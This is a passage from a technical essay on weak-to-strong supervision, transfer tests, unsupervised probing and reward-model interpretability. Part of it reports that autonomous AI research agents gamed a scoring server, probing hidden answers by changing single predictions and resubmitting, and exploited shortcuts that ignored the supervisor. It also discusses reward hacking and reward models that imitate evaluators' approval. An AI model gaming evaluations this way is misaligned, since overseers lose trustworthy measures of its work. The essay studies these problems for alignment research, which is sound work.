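In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much higher PGR. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the technical details in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. The supervisor was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, which is what a reward model does. Some test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples, and others came from different datasets, including RewardBench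 2.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, and the best reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem as autonomous agents, proposing methods, running experiments and sharing their findings. They reached 0.97 after five days and 800 hours of combined work. The whole effort cost about $18,000.

One of their methods, with a PGR of 0.93, illustrates how a student can get past its supervisor's mistakes. It has three parts:

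1. It trains a probe on the student's activations, without labels, to find a direction that separates better responses from worse ones.
2. It gives more weight to training examples on which the probe and the supervisor agree.
3. It adjusts the student so that its verdict stays confident and reverses when the two responses swap places.

This seems to work because the student has already learned a lot about which responses are better. But this consistency does not favor the intended rule over the approval rule. A reward model that predicts the reviewers' verdict on patch A could be equally confident and would reverse its answer just as consistently if the patches were swapped.

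Wen, Qiu and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, changing only settings such as the learning rate. The best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about double the human-tuned result. The second reached 0.75 on mathematics but lowered performance on code. It relied on the student's judgments before training, which were much weaker for code.

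Wen, Qiu and colleagues also tried a method with production training infrastructure on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger commercial model. The model's score on a preference test rose by half a percentage point, within the noise. Anthropic describes the method as the agents' most effective, but Wen, Qiu and colleagues identify it as one that had reached 0.78 on the chat task. They suspect they failed to draw out what the model knew because they asked it only for a one-word choice between two responses.

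The figure of 0.97 probably overestimates how well the method would do on new chat data. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so test scores influenced their choices. For example, they trained with many random seeds, kept the version that scored best, and built on it. They also extracted hidden answers by changing a single prediction, resubmitting, and seeing whether the score went up. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. The 0.94 and 0.47 on new tasks are better evidence, although the researchers tuned settings there too.

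Other shortcuts matter more for transfer tests in general. On the mathematics task, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor altogether. On the code task, agents worked out which model had written each program and which models tended to be right. Methods built on such patterns also did well on the harder test problems, because the patterns held there too. A good score on hard problems therefore does not show that a model learned to judge them, since some other feature may predict the right answer on both easy and hard problems.

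The agents also had a server that held the right answers, which a developer facing uncheckable outputs would lack. They found the best method by testing many against those hidden labels over hundreds of hours. For memory patches that nobody can judge, the company would have to apply a method chosen elsewhere and trust it, as Wen, Qiu and colleagues did with Sonnet 4.

### An induction over past shifts in difficulty

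A successful transfer test shows that training at one level of difficulty produced good judgments at a higher level, in one domain and across one gap in difficulty. This is inductive evidence that it may do so again. As with repeated training runs, even after 20 independent successes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance that another such test would fail is about 14%.

The shift the company cares about differs from all 20 because it ends in outputs that nobody can check. Each test needed hidden answers, which existed only because somebody could produce them. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to questions such as unsolved scientific problems, where almost no amount of human effort yields reliable labels.

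Questions that people have answered may also be easier for a network, because people write their answers down. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the hard test questions were in their models' pretraining data. Burns and colleagues call a broader version of this problem pretraining leakage. Their student models were trained on a great deal of human-level work, while knowledge beyond the human level might exist in a network only in a form that no one expressed in its training data. In the one experiment they offer in reply, a vision model pretrained on unlabeled images, and so never shown the categories, did considerably better than AlexNet, the much older network that supervised it.

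A defender of transfer tests can also reply that a network computes its score for a pair of patches in the same way whether or not a specialist could tell which patch is better. If transfer has held past the limit of what each weaker group of evaluators can judge, a critic should explain why it would fail exactly at the limit of the strongest group.

There is such an explanation, because "what the evaluators would conclude" can refer to different evaluators:

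| Rule that the reward model follows | Pairs that hurried reviewers misjudge but specialists settle | Pairs that specialists misjudge |
|---|---|---|
| Predict hurried reviewers | Wrong | Usually wrong |
| Predict specialists with a week | Right | Wrong |
| Intended rule | Right | Right |

A transfer test can rule out the rule in the first row, but it cannot distinguish the second from the third, because those two agree wherever the specialists' answers are correct. A language model is trained on many careful expert reviews, so a reward model built from it could plausibly learn to predict such reviews, even from the labels of hurried reviewers.

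The test is most informative if the company trains the reward model on the labels of its weakest evaluators and holds out those of its strongest. If a reward model trained on ten-minute verdicts matched the specialists, it would have surpassed the evaluators it learned from by a measurable amount. Adding the specialists' labels to the training data would probably improve the reward model, but the company could then no longer use those labels to test transfer, and it would be training the network to predict specialists.

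### Whose mistakes the reward model copies

Burns and colleagues point out that a weak model is an imperfect stand-in for a person. Their student models learned mostly from human writing and had no special reason to represent a small network's errors. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think and say, so a human supervisor's mistakes could be much easier to copy. Their initial experiments with simulated supervisors support this concern, because students generalized better when the supervisor's errors were harder to imitate. If people's errors are easier to copy than a small model's, the published PGRs overestimate how well human supervision would work.

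The bias could also be in the opposite direction. A small network may judge by something as simple as length, which any large network can copy, while a tired reviewer's mistakes may be partly random. Nobody can tell which effect is larger from experiments with model supervisors alone.

Using people as the weak supervisors would settle the question for one domain. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having third graders supervise a strong model. The company could run a similar test by training the reward model on reviewers' ten-minute verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and then checking the model's judgments on the comparisons that the reviewers got wrong.

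This test takes a lot of specialist time because only comparisons the reviewers misjudged can show whether the reward model favors correct answers or copies the reviewers' judgments. If specialists spend a week on each of 60 comparisons and the reviewers misjudged one in five, the test has 12 useful cases. Even if the reward model gets all 12 right, it could still be copying up to 22% of the reviewers' mistakes, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 useful cases, all judged correctly, or about 295 weeks of specialist work.

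Planting faults in working patches would be faster. An engineer could move the line that releases the memory, for example, and know the right answer without a week of study. The company could produce hundreds of pairs of working and faulty patches, show them to hurried reviewers, and keep the pairs that fooled them. But the test would include only the kinds of faults that engineers had thought to plant.

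## Finding out whether a good transfer result is misleading

A reward model can do well on hard problems while following a rule its developers never intended, if that rule picks the right answer to most of them. Suppose specialists have settled 100 hard comparisons for the company, and in 90 of them the better patch also looks more like ordinary published code. A reward model that prefers familiar-looking code would get 90 right, and one that follows the intended rule might get 98. If the company's model scores 91, it seems to have transferred well, but the result fits the familiarity rule better than the intended one.

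Only the 10 comparisons in which the better patch looks unusual can distinguish the two rules. A discriminating set contains only comparisons like these, where the correct answer is known and the intended rule and a specific rival pick differently. For the approval rule, planted faults that fooled hurried reviewers form such a set.

The mix of cases determines how much a score can reveal:

| Comparisons in which the better patch looks more familiar | Score under the familiarity rule | Score from guessing | Score under the intended rule |
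|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 98% |
| 0% | 0% | 50% | 98% |

If the better patch looked familiar in half the test pairs and unusual in the other half, the company could not tell a model that prefers familiar code from one that cannot judge the patches at all. A discriminating set, in which the better patch always looks unusual, separates them, because the model that prefers familiar code scores far below chance. But a model that prefers unusual code would get a perfect score on that set. The company should therefore also keep a matching set in which the better patch looks familiar, and report the two scores separately.

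### Reward models that favored familiar text

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, tested reward models on 69 distribution shifts, each pairing a training dataset with a different test dataset. Most of their results come from a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained to pick the better of two responses. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the contrast between two groups of tests is still instructive.

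The "extreme" shifts change the task a great deal without targeting any particular mistake. Examples include moving from cooking to mathematics, from easy to hard problems, or from English to Spanish. Each "probing" shift targets a suspected wrong rule. In one, the better response is always the shorter one during training and always the longer one in the test.

Clymer and colleagues measured transfer by elicitation:

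elicitation = S / T,

where S is the model's accuracy on the test dataset after training on the other dataset, and T is the ceiling, its accuracy after training on data like the test. After training on Python programming problems, the reward model got 84% of US history comparisons right, an elicitation of 87%. The measure can flatter a model, though, because guessing already gives an elicitation of at least 50%.

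Models that had done well on extreme shifts often failed when Clymer and colleagues gave them probing tests:

| Training data | Test | Accuracy | Accuracy after training on data like the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python problems | Questions that invite common misconceptions | 58.8% | 93.9% |
| Python problems | Science questions that ask for a wrong answer | 42.4% | 95.2% |
| Mathematics | Instructions with a reward for disobeying them | 45.6% | 91.9% |
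| US history | Requests for an unhelpful response | 12.4% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13.2% | 100% |
| Pattern puzzles | One test of flattery | 94.4% | 96.8% |

The last row shows that the same network could learn to choose the right response every time. The two scores near 13% are the most revealing, because a model that merely lacked the skill would score about 50%, whereas these models usually chose the wrong response.

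Clymer and colleagues traced many of the mistakes to a preference for text with low perplexity, which is text that is predictable to a language model, such as typical internet prose. On test comparisons, the fine-tuned reward model chose the response with lower perplexity under LLaMA before fine-tuning 70% of the time, and the correct response only 66% of the time.

This habit might come from the training data, where good responses usually had lower perplexity. However, the strength of that pattern only weakly predicted how many mistakes the two judges shared (a correlation of 0.2). Clymer and colleagues suggest that a network may instead be more sensitive to features that were common in pretraining, but they call their evidence for this weak. If they are right, a reward model could prefer patch A even if reviewers had labeled every comparison correctly, because short, well-commented code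 resembles its pretraining data.

The benchmark that gives the paper its name consists of 15 of the hardest shifts. The most successful of seven training methods, Mass Mean Shift, averages the activations for good responses and for bad ones, and scores new responses along the line between the two averages. It beat the crude judge by an average of 12%, out of a possible 48% or so, but it was close to random, or worse, on 6 of the 15 shifts. Clymer and colleagues warn that a reward model used in training has to generalize well in the worst case, since the model it trains may learn to exploit its weak points.

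The GENIES paper also points out that a model could do well on every task in the benchmark by imitating human judgment, so even a perfect score would not rule out the approval rule.

### A consistency check that an opinion can pass

If labels can teach the wrong rule, a developer might try to do without them. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which looks inside a language model for a signal that behaves as truth should. Burns later led the weak-to-strong study. The method has four steps:

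1. Write each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No".
2. Record the model's activations for both versions.
3. Subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each of them, and do the same for the "No" versions, so that the final word no longer separates the two groups.
4. Train a probe to turn each activation into a probability that the statement is true.

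The probe never sees a right answer. If it gives the "Yes" version a probability of p and the "No" version a probability of q, training minimizes

(p − (1 − q))² + min(p, q)².

The first term penalizes probabilities that do not add up to 1, and the second penalizes probabilities that do not clearly favor one version. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 for both versions gives 0.25 and 0.9 for both gives 1.45.

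Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, after correcting for any general lean toward one answer, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the right answers gave 83.7%. In one model, misleading examples in the prompt lowered the accuracy of direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed accurate. Burns and colleagues argued that few features other than truth would satisfy both the consistency and confidence terms of the CCS objective.

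*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that for every yes-or-no feature of a question, such as whether a reviewer would approve a patch, there is a probe that tracks the feature and has a penalty of 0. The probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version when the feature is present, and the reverse when it is absent. The penalty is 0 because the two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0. The theorem shows only that such a probe exists. Which probe training finds depends on inductive bias.

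Farquhar and colleagues then tested what training does find, mainly using Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The first task was to decide whether a film review was positive. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each review, the probes judged the reviews no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes had learned to detect the added word perfectly. Two simpler methods that look for the most prominent pattern in the activations also picked up the word.

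Next, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and she called the review positive or negative at random. The probes predicted Alice's opinion and largely ignored the review. In a subtler version, the prompt never gave her opinion on the text in question, but earlier examples showed her always answering wrongly about companies because she disliked capitalism. The CCS probes had the same data and differed only in their random starting values, but nearly half of them gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. The simpler methods mostly gave the right answer here.

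Alice plays the part of the company's reviewers. A probe that tracks an evaluator's opinion is as consistent under negation as one that tracks the truth. Farquhar and colleagues caution that their probes may not have represented Alice's beliefs, since a probe that checked whether two sentiment words in the prompt matched would give the same results. Either way, the probes were not tracking the quality of the film review. Probes trained on the right answers worked well in all the experiments, so the activations contained the information, but the search without labels found something else.

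### Conditions that convenient test sets leave out

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, extended this work to more methods and more realistic data. They compared CCS and related probes with methods that only change the prompt, and with an easy-to-hard probe trained on simple labeled statements about which of two things is larger. All the methods used a Llama 3.1 model to judge whether a statement was true, without written reasoning. They argue that earlier tests were too easy because they usually lacked three conditions that real tasks often have.

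A feature more prominent than truth can lower a method's accuracy. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school math problem from the GSM8K dataset. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt included a sentence saying that a professor favored one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Extra punctuation in one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a different verb tense by less than 2.

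Features already in the data also skewed the results. In LIAR, a collection of political statements, a statement's truth is uncorrelated with its political leaning. When the prompt asked about leaning, every method followed the instruction. When it asked about factual correctness, nearly every method still gave answers that matched leaning better than correctness. Similarly, on comments from news sites, most methods tracked toxicity at least as closely as sexual explicitness, even when the prompt asked about explicitness.

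Real data often contain few failures, as the company's audit did, and this should be a problem for CCS. If every claim in the training set is correct, every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between truth and falsehood along with the difference between the words.

The mathematics results only partly support the argument above, which implies that CCS should do worse when the training solutions are all right or all wrong. Compared with training on balanced data, CCS did much worse when every solution was right, but as well or better when every solution was wrong.

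The second dataset contained sequences of computer commands, and the task was to rank safe sequences above malicious ones. Canavan and colleagues measured success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen safe sequence ranks above a randomly chosen malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them exceeded 0.75. The easy-to-hard probe, which did not use those sequences, reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama but only 0.67 with the 8-billion one. Performance was already low on balanced data. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the work, attributes this partly to prominent features such as length.

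**Questions with no right answer.** Canavan and colleagues mixed the mathematics solutions with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership, and used the larger Llama. A good method would give opinions a middling score and save its extreme scores for mathematics. They measured this by

relative confidence = ½ Var(G) / Var(X),

where G is the set of scores on mathematics, P is the set of scores on opinions, and X is an equal mixture of the two. The result approaches 1 if the opinions all score near the average for mathematics, and is 0.5 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

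Some methods ranked right solutions above wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.8, but none had a relative confidence of 60% or more. If the scores on opinions and mathematics have the same average, 60% means the opinion scores vary two-thirds as much as the mathematics scores. One prompting method, in which the model repeatedly relabels examples using its own earlier labels, marked every politically liberal answer as correct. Some probes had only learned to tell mathematics from politics.

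Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies, neither of which worked reliably. The first trains a probe on labeled easy examples and the CCS penalty for hard ones at the same time, in the hope that the easy labels will rule out irrelevant features. The second combines the votes of up to 256 probes, in case at least one of them tracks the truth. It weights each vote by the probe's agreement with the others or by its accuracy on the easy examples. Combining probes based on the directions of greatest variation avoided the political-leaning mistake in LIAR but not the toxicity mistake in the news comments. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) proposes subtracting averages within clusters of similar activations to remove distracting features, but this did not noticeably help when Canavan and colleagues tried it with the professor's opinion.

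These results probably somewhat overstate how well the probes work. Canavan and colleagues chose the network layer that worked best for CCS on ordinary mathematics problems, and used the right answers to decide which end of an unsupervised probe's scale meant "true". A developer who could not check the outputs could do neither on the task itself. But they did not test fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training, and they acknowledge that mixing mathematics with political opinions is artificial. The methods also judged statements, whereas a reward model scores pairs of outputs, though the company's reward model could face all three conditions.

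### Testing the company's reward model against its rivals

The company can turn these failures into a procedure:

1. **List the rival rules.** Useful sources are known reviewer errors, published failures such as a preference for familiar text, and any feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data.
2. **Build a discriminating set for each rival.** Each set needs known answers and a matching set in which the rival picks correctly. To check that the network is able to judge the set, the company can train a separate copy on similar examples, as Clymer and colleagues did to measure T.
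3. **Report the worst score as well as the mean.** The company should also give the number of comparisons behind each score.
4. **Test confidence on comparisons with no right answer.** The reward model's confidence should fall on them.

With invented scores, the results of the second and third steps might look like this:

| Rival rule | Comparisons in the discriminating set | Score |
|---|---|---|
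| Pick what hurried reviewers would approve | Planted faults that fooled the reviewers | 94% |
| Prefer familiar-looking code | The better patch has an unusual style | 96% |
| Prefer the shorter patch | The shorter patch is faulty | 97% |
| Agree with a stated opinion | A senior engineer's note endorses the faulty patch | 38% |

The mean is 81%, which might seem respectable for difficult material. The score of 38% means that the reward model usually chooses a faulty patch when a note endorses it. If such notes appear in 1% of daily comparisons, they add only about 0.6 percentage points to the overall error rate. But if the company trains a coding model on these scores, that model could learn to attach an endorsement to everything it writes.

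The lowest of several scores will look bad partly by chance, so each set has to be larger than a single set would need to be. For one set, 59 correct picks in a row support the claim that the error rate is below 5%. To make that claim about all four sets at once, the company would need 86 in a row on each.

For the fourth step, the company could use a request that does not specify the workload and two patches that are each faster under a different workload. The scores should be nearly equal, since a 3-point lead would mean 95% confidence in a choice that nobody could justify. If the company plans to send low-confidence comparisons to specialists, that plan fails when the reward model assigns high confidence to comparisons that the available information cannot settle. However, confidence is a poor test of the approval rule, because reviewers would be sure that patch A is better and a model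 that predicts their verdict might also have high confidence.

A few training examples can be enough to fix a failure that a test reveals. When Clymer and colleagues replaced 6 of 650 training examples with examples of the tested kind, the results changed completely for most of the shifts they tried. But the preference for shorter responses persisted even when 10% of the training examples contradicted it. After a repair, the company needs a new discriminating set, because a model trained on one set may have learned only the particular examples in it.

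### Rivals that nobody listed

The procedure covers only the rules someone thought of. Burns suggested after the CCS paper that a network might contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, because representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a language model predict internet text, and each of those sets of beliefs could pass for the truth in a consistency check. For code, the list might include the opinions of beginners, security experts, and the maintainers of a particular project, who may all agree on date functions.

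The company could roughly estimate how many rivals its list is missing by having two teams write lists separately. Suppose one team finds 12 rivals, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's rivals. If it also found about half of all the rivals, there are about 20, and the combined list of 16 is missing about 4. Biologists use the same arithmetic to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. It assumes that the teams work independently and that every rival is equally easy to think of. Two teams of engineers with similar training will tend to miss the same rivals, so 4 is probably too low.

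The procedure cannot rule out some rivals even after someone names them. For example, if specialists are the company's strongest evaluators, the company cannot build a discriminating set for the rule that predicts the specialists' verdicts.

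## Comparing how reward models compute the same scores

Two reward models may pick the same patch in every comparison the company can settle, yet compute their picks differently. One might trace when the program releases a block of memory, while the other responds to tidy code and a confident description. No discriminating set will separate two such models, but their activations might. If they do, premise 5, that the developers have no internal evidence separating the two rules, is false.

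### Two classifiers that agree on every available input

In 2024 Samuel Marks, an AI safety researcher, posed this situation as a research problem about classifiers, which are networks that sort inputs into categories. A reward model acts as a classifier when it picks the better of two patches. Two classifiers C₁ and C₂ are behaviorally identical on a set of inputs if C₁(x) = C₂(x) for every input x in the set. In Marks's problem, C₁ and C₂ are behaviorally identical, but only one reaches its answers the way its developers intended. The task is to predict which will be more accurate on a wider range of inputs.

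Researchers may study the activations of both networks. They may not use any labeled example on which the two give different answers, because a handful of those would settle the matter. The problem has a hard version and a relaxed one:

| What researchers may use | Hard version | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs on which the classifiers agree | Yes | Yes |
| Activations of both networks | Yes | Yes |
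| Unrelated unlabeled data, such as pretraining text | Yes | Yes |
| Unlabeled inputs on which the classifiers disagree | No | Yes |
| Right answers for those inputs | No | No |

The company faces the hard version of the problem before release, when it has only the comparisons its reviewers can check, and the relaxed version once real memory patches arrive.

The setup isolates the contribution of internal evidence because results on the shared inputs cannot favor either classifier. Anyone who does better than chance must be relying on the networks' internals or on prior beliefs about what training tends to produce. Marks chose classifiers because two systems that write text or take actions rarely produce identical outputs, so researchers would have to specify which small differences an evaluator could notice.

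### An experiment with professions and gender

Marks and colleagues solved a simple case of the hard version in 2024. Their solution is now mainly of historical interest because they used Pythia-70M, a language model with only 70 million parameters, but it remains the clearest illustration of the method.

A classifier was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. Every professor in the training data was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender fit the labels as well as profession did. On a balanced set that also contained female professors and male nurses, the classifier's predictions matched gender 87% of the time and profession 62% of the time. If all four groups were the same size, these figures imply that the classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but that its predictions for female professors and male nurses matched their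 gender about 75% of the time.

The researchers then looked for the problem without using the balanced set:

1. They trained sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Pythia-70M into features.
2. They estimated how much each feature affected the classifier's answers on the ambiguous biographies, and kept the 67 most influential ones.
3. They labeled each of the 67 by reading the passages on which it was most active and the words it made the model more likely to produce. They judged that 55 were about gender.
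4. They set those 55 features permanently to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy for profession on the balanced set |
|---|---|
| After ordinary training on the ambiguous data | 62% |
| With the 55 gender features removed | 89% |
| With its final layer also retrained on the ambiguous data | 93% |

A classifier trained directly on balanced data scored no higher than 93%. The researchers used the correct labels for female professors and male nurses only to measure these results. They had just one classifier to judge, whereas the formal problem includes a pair, and Marks thinks the task was harder without a good classifier for comparison.

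This was easier because the researchers had created the ambiguity themselves, so they knew which two rules to look for. Gender is also easy to recognize in a list of passages, and they could safely assume that it should not decide someone's profession.

Another researcher questioned whether the experiment met the conditions of the hard version, because the sparse autoencoders were trained on general internet text. That text presumably mentions male nurses, so the labels might depend on inputs that aren't allowed in the hard version. Marks replied that the ambiguous biographies would probably have been enough, because some features were active only on female pronouns. Those biographies cannot rule out a feature that responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but he considered that hypothesis far-fetched, much like Goodman's "grue". He expects such hypotheses to be harder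 to dismiss in larger models with subtler behavior.

### What researchers have found inside reward models

A reward model usually ends in a simple step. The network turns the request and the response into a long list of activations h, and the score is

r = w · h + b,

where w holds one learned weight per activation and b is a constant. Each layer adds its own contribution to h, so the score splits exactly into one term for each part of the network. It is tempting to read the largest terms as the causes of the score.

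Nadaf (2026) tested that reading in *reward-lens* on two openly available reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, each with about 8 billion parameters. In every category examined, the last feed-forward layer, a block that transforms the activations at each position, was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 comparisons. Nadaf then used activation patching, which replaces one part's activations on the preferred response with its activations on the rejected one and measures the change in score. On one Skywork comparison, the last feed-forward layer contributed 5.6 points, but replacing its activations hardly changed the score. Replacing those of the first feed-forward layer, whose contribution was unremarkable, changed the score by 30.3 points.

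The correlation between ranking the network's parts by contribution and ranking them by patching effect averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in ArmoRM. Nadaf used only three comparisons per model, so the exact figures mean little, but a large contribution is clearly a poor guide to causal importance. A large patching effect in the first layers also does not show that the judgment is made there, because those layers process the words themselves, and replacing their output deprives every later layer of the text it needs.

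Nadaf also extracted directions in the activations for six concepts and added each one to Skywork's activations:

| Concept added | Change in score per unit added |
|---|---|
| Agreement | +1.00 |
| Verbosity | +0.91 |
| Helpfulness | +0.85 |
| Formality | +0.83 |
| Confidence | +0.77 |
| Hedging | +0.71 |

The directions labeled confidence and hedging both raised the score, although the two traits are close to opposites. When Nadaf compared Skywork's scores for plain and overconfident versions of the same response, the overconfident versions scored lower, although that test used only two pairs. The labels therefore did not predict the model's behavior. The six directions may share a component that means something like "better response". The sizes of the score changes are also less informative than they look, because each is about 2.9 times the direction's alignment with w, which the arithmetic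 of the final step would produce by itself.

Nadaf has proposed a more demanding test but not run it. Developers would leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the diagnostics to predict that reinforcement learning would damage that quality, and then check whether it did.

Another approach builds the features into the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, cut a Llama 3 model off at its middle layer, inserted a sparse autoencoder, and computed the score as

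r = Σ zᵢ × wᵢ,

where zᵢ is the activity of feature i and wᵢ is its weight. The language model GPT-4o wrote a label for each feature after reading passages on which it was active. The reward model scored 73.6% on RewardBench 2, slightly above the models it was compared with, though well below the best score that Malik and colleagues report.

Some of the labels look too generous. For example, the passages for a feature labeled as ethical considerations include a routine closing line that invites further questions. Zhang and colleagues tested the feature most associated with safe responses on one benchmark by increasing its weight and rescoring RewardBench 2. Scores rose for the good responses to safety requests and barely changed for everything else, including the bad responses to those requests. Part of this result is arithmetic, since a weight affects only responses on which its feature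 is active. But the feature also had to be active on the right responses in a new benchmark, which was a modest successful prediction.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, validated their features by altering the training data. They first ranked features by how differently they responded to chosen and rejected responses:

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C).

Here hᵢ⁺ and hᵢ⁻ are the feature's total activity on the chosen and rejected responses, and C is an average over all features that keeps rarely active ones from getting extreme scores. A feature with totals of 300 and 60 scores 0.4 if C is 240. GPT-4o then rated the top features for relevance to safety, which left 32. On a separate sample of 500 features, its ratings exactly matched human ratings more than 80% of the time.

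Shi and colleagues used the 32 features to find the training pairs that taught safety most strongly, reversed the labels of a small number of them, and trained new reward models. These did much worse on safety and about as well on ordinary chat. Removing the pairs that scored lowest on the features improved safety. This is good evidence that the features track something in the data that matters for safety. But it would not help the company separate its two rules, because a feature for "reviewers will approve this" would rank as high as one for "this works".

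A different line of work finds biases by searching over responses. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 words and word fragments, as a one-word answer to the question "What is the greatest thing ever?" One model gave its top scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and another from the same developer to "freedom". Several words for minority groups were among the lowest-scoring tokens. Many of the models scored common words higher than rare ones, even after allowing for how positive the words were, which resembles the preference for familiar text that Clymer and colleagues found.

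This is behavioral evidence despite the paper's title, but searching every possible short answer can expose a rule that nobody had thought to look for. To check the results against people, Christian and colleagues used 1.8 million crowdsourced comparisons of more than 7,000 things, people and concepts. The average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.29 between a model and people and 0.55 between two models, so a model ordered a random pair the same way as people about 65% of the time and the same way as another model about 78% of the time. "Black people" ranked about 200th in the human comparisons and about 6,600th on average in the models' scores.

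Pretraining probably causes some of these differences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces value differences between reward models to the language models their developers started from. Its strongest evidence is that the differences reappeared in new reward models trained from different starting models, with the source and quantity of the preference data controlled. So if the company's reward model shares a bias with the language model it started from, more labels of the same kind may not remove it.

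Other recent work lists features without causal tests. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature active on mathematical symbols and another that seems to mark evaluative language but also responds to common function words. The paper calls the second label suggestive and makes no causal claim for either feature. *IR³* (2026) proposes a scorecard that splits a reconstructed reward into features, so auditors can look for those linked to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its developers wanted.

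### From a feature to a tested prediction

These studies suggest a procedure for the company:

1. **Find the features that cause picks.** The company uses contributions to make a shortlist, then removes or replaces each feature on checkable comparisons and measures the effect.
2. **Label them.** Two people who do not see each other's answers write a label for each feature.
3. **Predict a disagreement.** If several influential features seem to respond to explanatory comments, the reward model should prefer a faulty patch with good comments to a working patch without any. The company writes down this prediction and its expected size.
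4. **Test the prediction where answers are known.** Engineers plant faults in working patches and add comments to the faulty versions.
5. **Remove the features.** The predicted mistakes should become rarer while ordinary accuracy stays about the same.

With invented numbers, the last two steps might give these results:

| Version of the reward model | Ordinary checkable comparisons | Faulty patch has the better comments |
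|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 98% | 34% |
| Six comment features removed | 96% | 88% |
| Six other features of similar strength removed | 97% | 36% |

The last row is a control. If removing six arbitrary features had also raised the score to 88%, the label "comments" would not have explained the increase.

Ablation, which means removing part of a network to see what changes, can mislead in other ways. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) examines the removal of single attention heads, the parallel units that gather information from earlier text, in the small language model GPT-2. One natural implementation zeroes part of a layer's output after the layer has mixed its heads together, so it does not isolate one head. Even with correct code, the test needs a measure with room to change, comparable parts of the network as controls, and data not used to choose the head.

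This procedure extends the earlier one because the rival rules come from the network itself. Both teams of engineers could have left the comment rule off their lists.

If removing the six features changes the pick in 15% of the comparisons between memory patches, then either the original or the edited model is wrong on at least 7.5% of them. The test on planted faults gives the company some reason to think the original is worse, but it cannot confirm this for memory patches.

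### What the labels are based on

The main objection is to the second step of the procedure, in which people label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it and the outputs it promotes. These are behavioral evidence about a smaller piece of the network. Suppose a feature is active on the better patch in all 500 checkable comparisons that the company inspects. Those comparisons fit both the label "this patch works" and the label "an expert would approve this patch". The five premises apply to the feature just as they applied to the whole reward model.

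Marks raised this objection himself. In the ELK version of his problem, one classifier reports what is true and the other reports what smart humans believe. He expected researchers to find the influential features fairly easily but fail completely at labeling them. The network might contain a feature for "true according to smart humans", and telling it apart from a feature for "true" could be as hard as telling the two classifiers apart.

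One reply is that some questions about features are much easier than the question about behavior. Nobody needed to understand the whole biography classifier to see that it relied on gender. In the vault, a model that wrongly reports a safe diamond must take the camera into account, so Marks considers "did the answer depend on the camera?" a promising question for these tools. The company could ask whether a pick depends on who submitted the patch, which should not affect whether the code leaks data. It could answer that question without internal evidence, by changing the name and rescoring the patch. The reply works best when the wrong rule uses information that the intended rule has no reason to use, but an approval rule based on expert opinion might use the same information about the code as the intended rule.

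Marks also hopes to label features by their role in the computation. For example, a feature that the network builds from the order in which a program allocates, reads and releases memory is more likely to track the leak than one it builds from the wording of the comments. In the same paper as the gender experiment, Marks and colleagues automatically catalogued thousands of small networks of interacting features, though he called this work slapdash and left open whether such a catalog would help. Labeling features this way could distinguish the intended rule from an imitation of hurried reviewers. It would be less useful for detecting an imitation of specialists, because a network that predicts what a specialist would conclude may also need to trace how the program uses memory.

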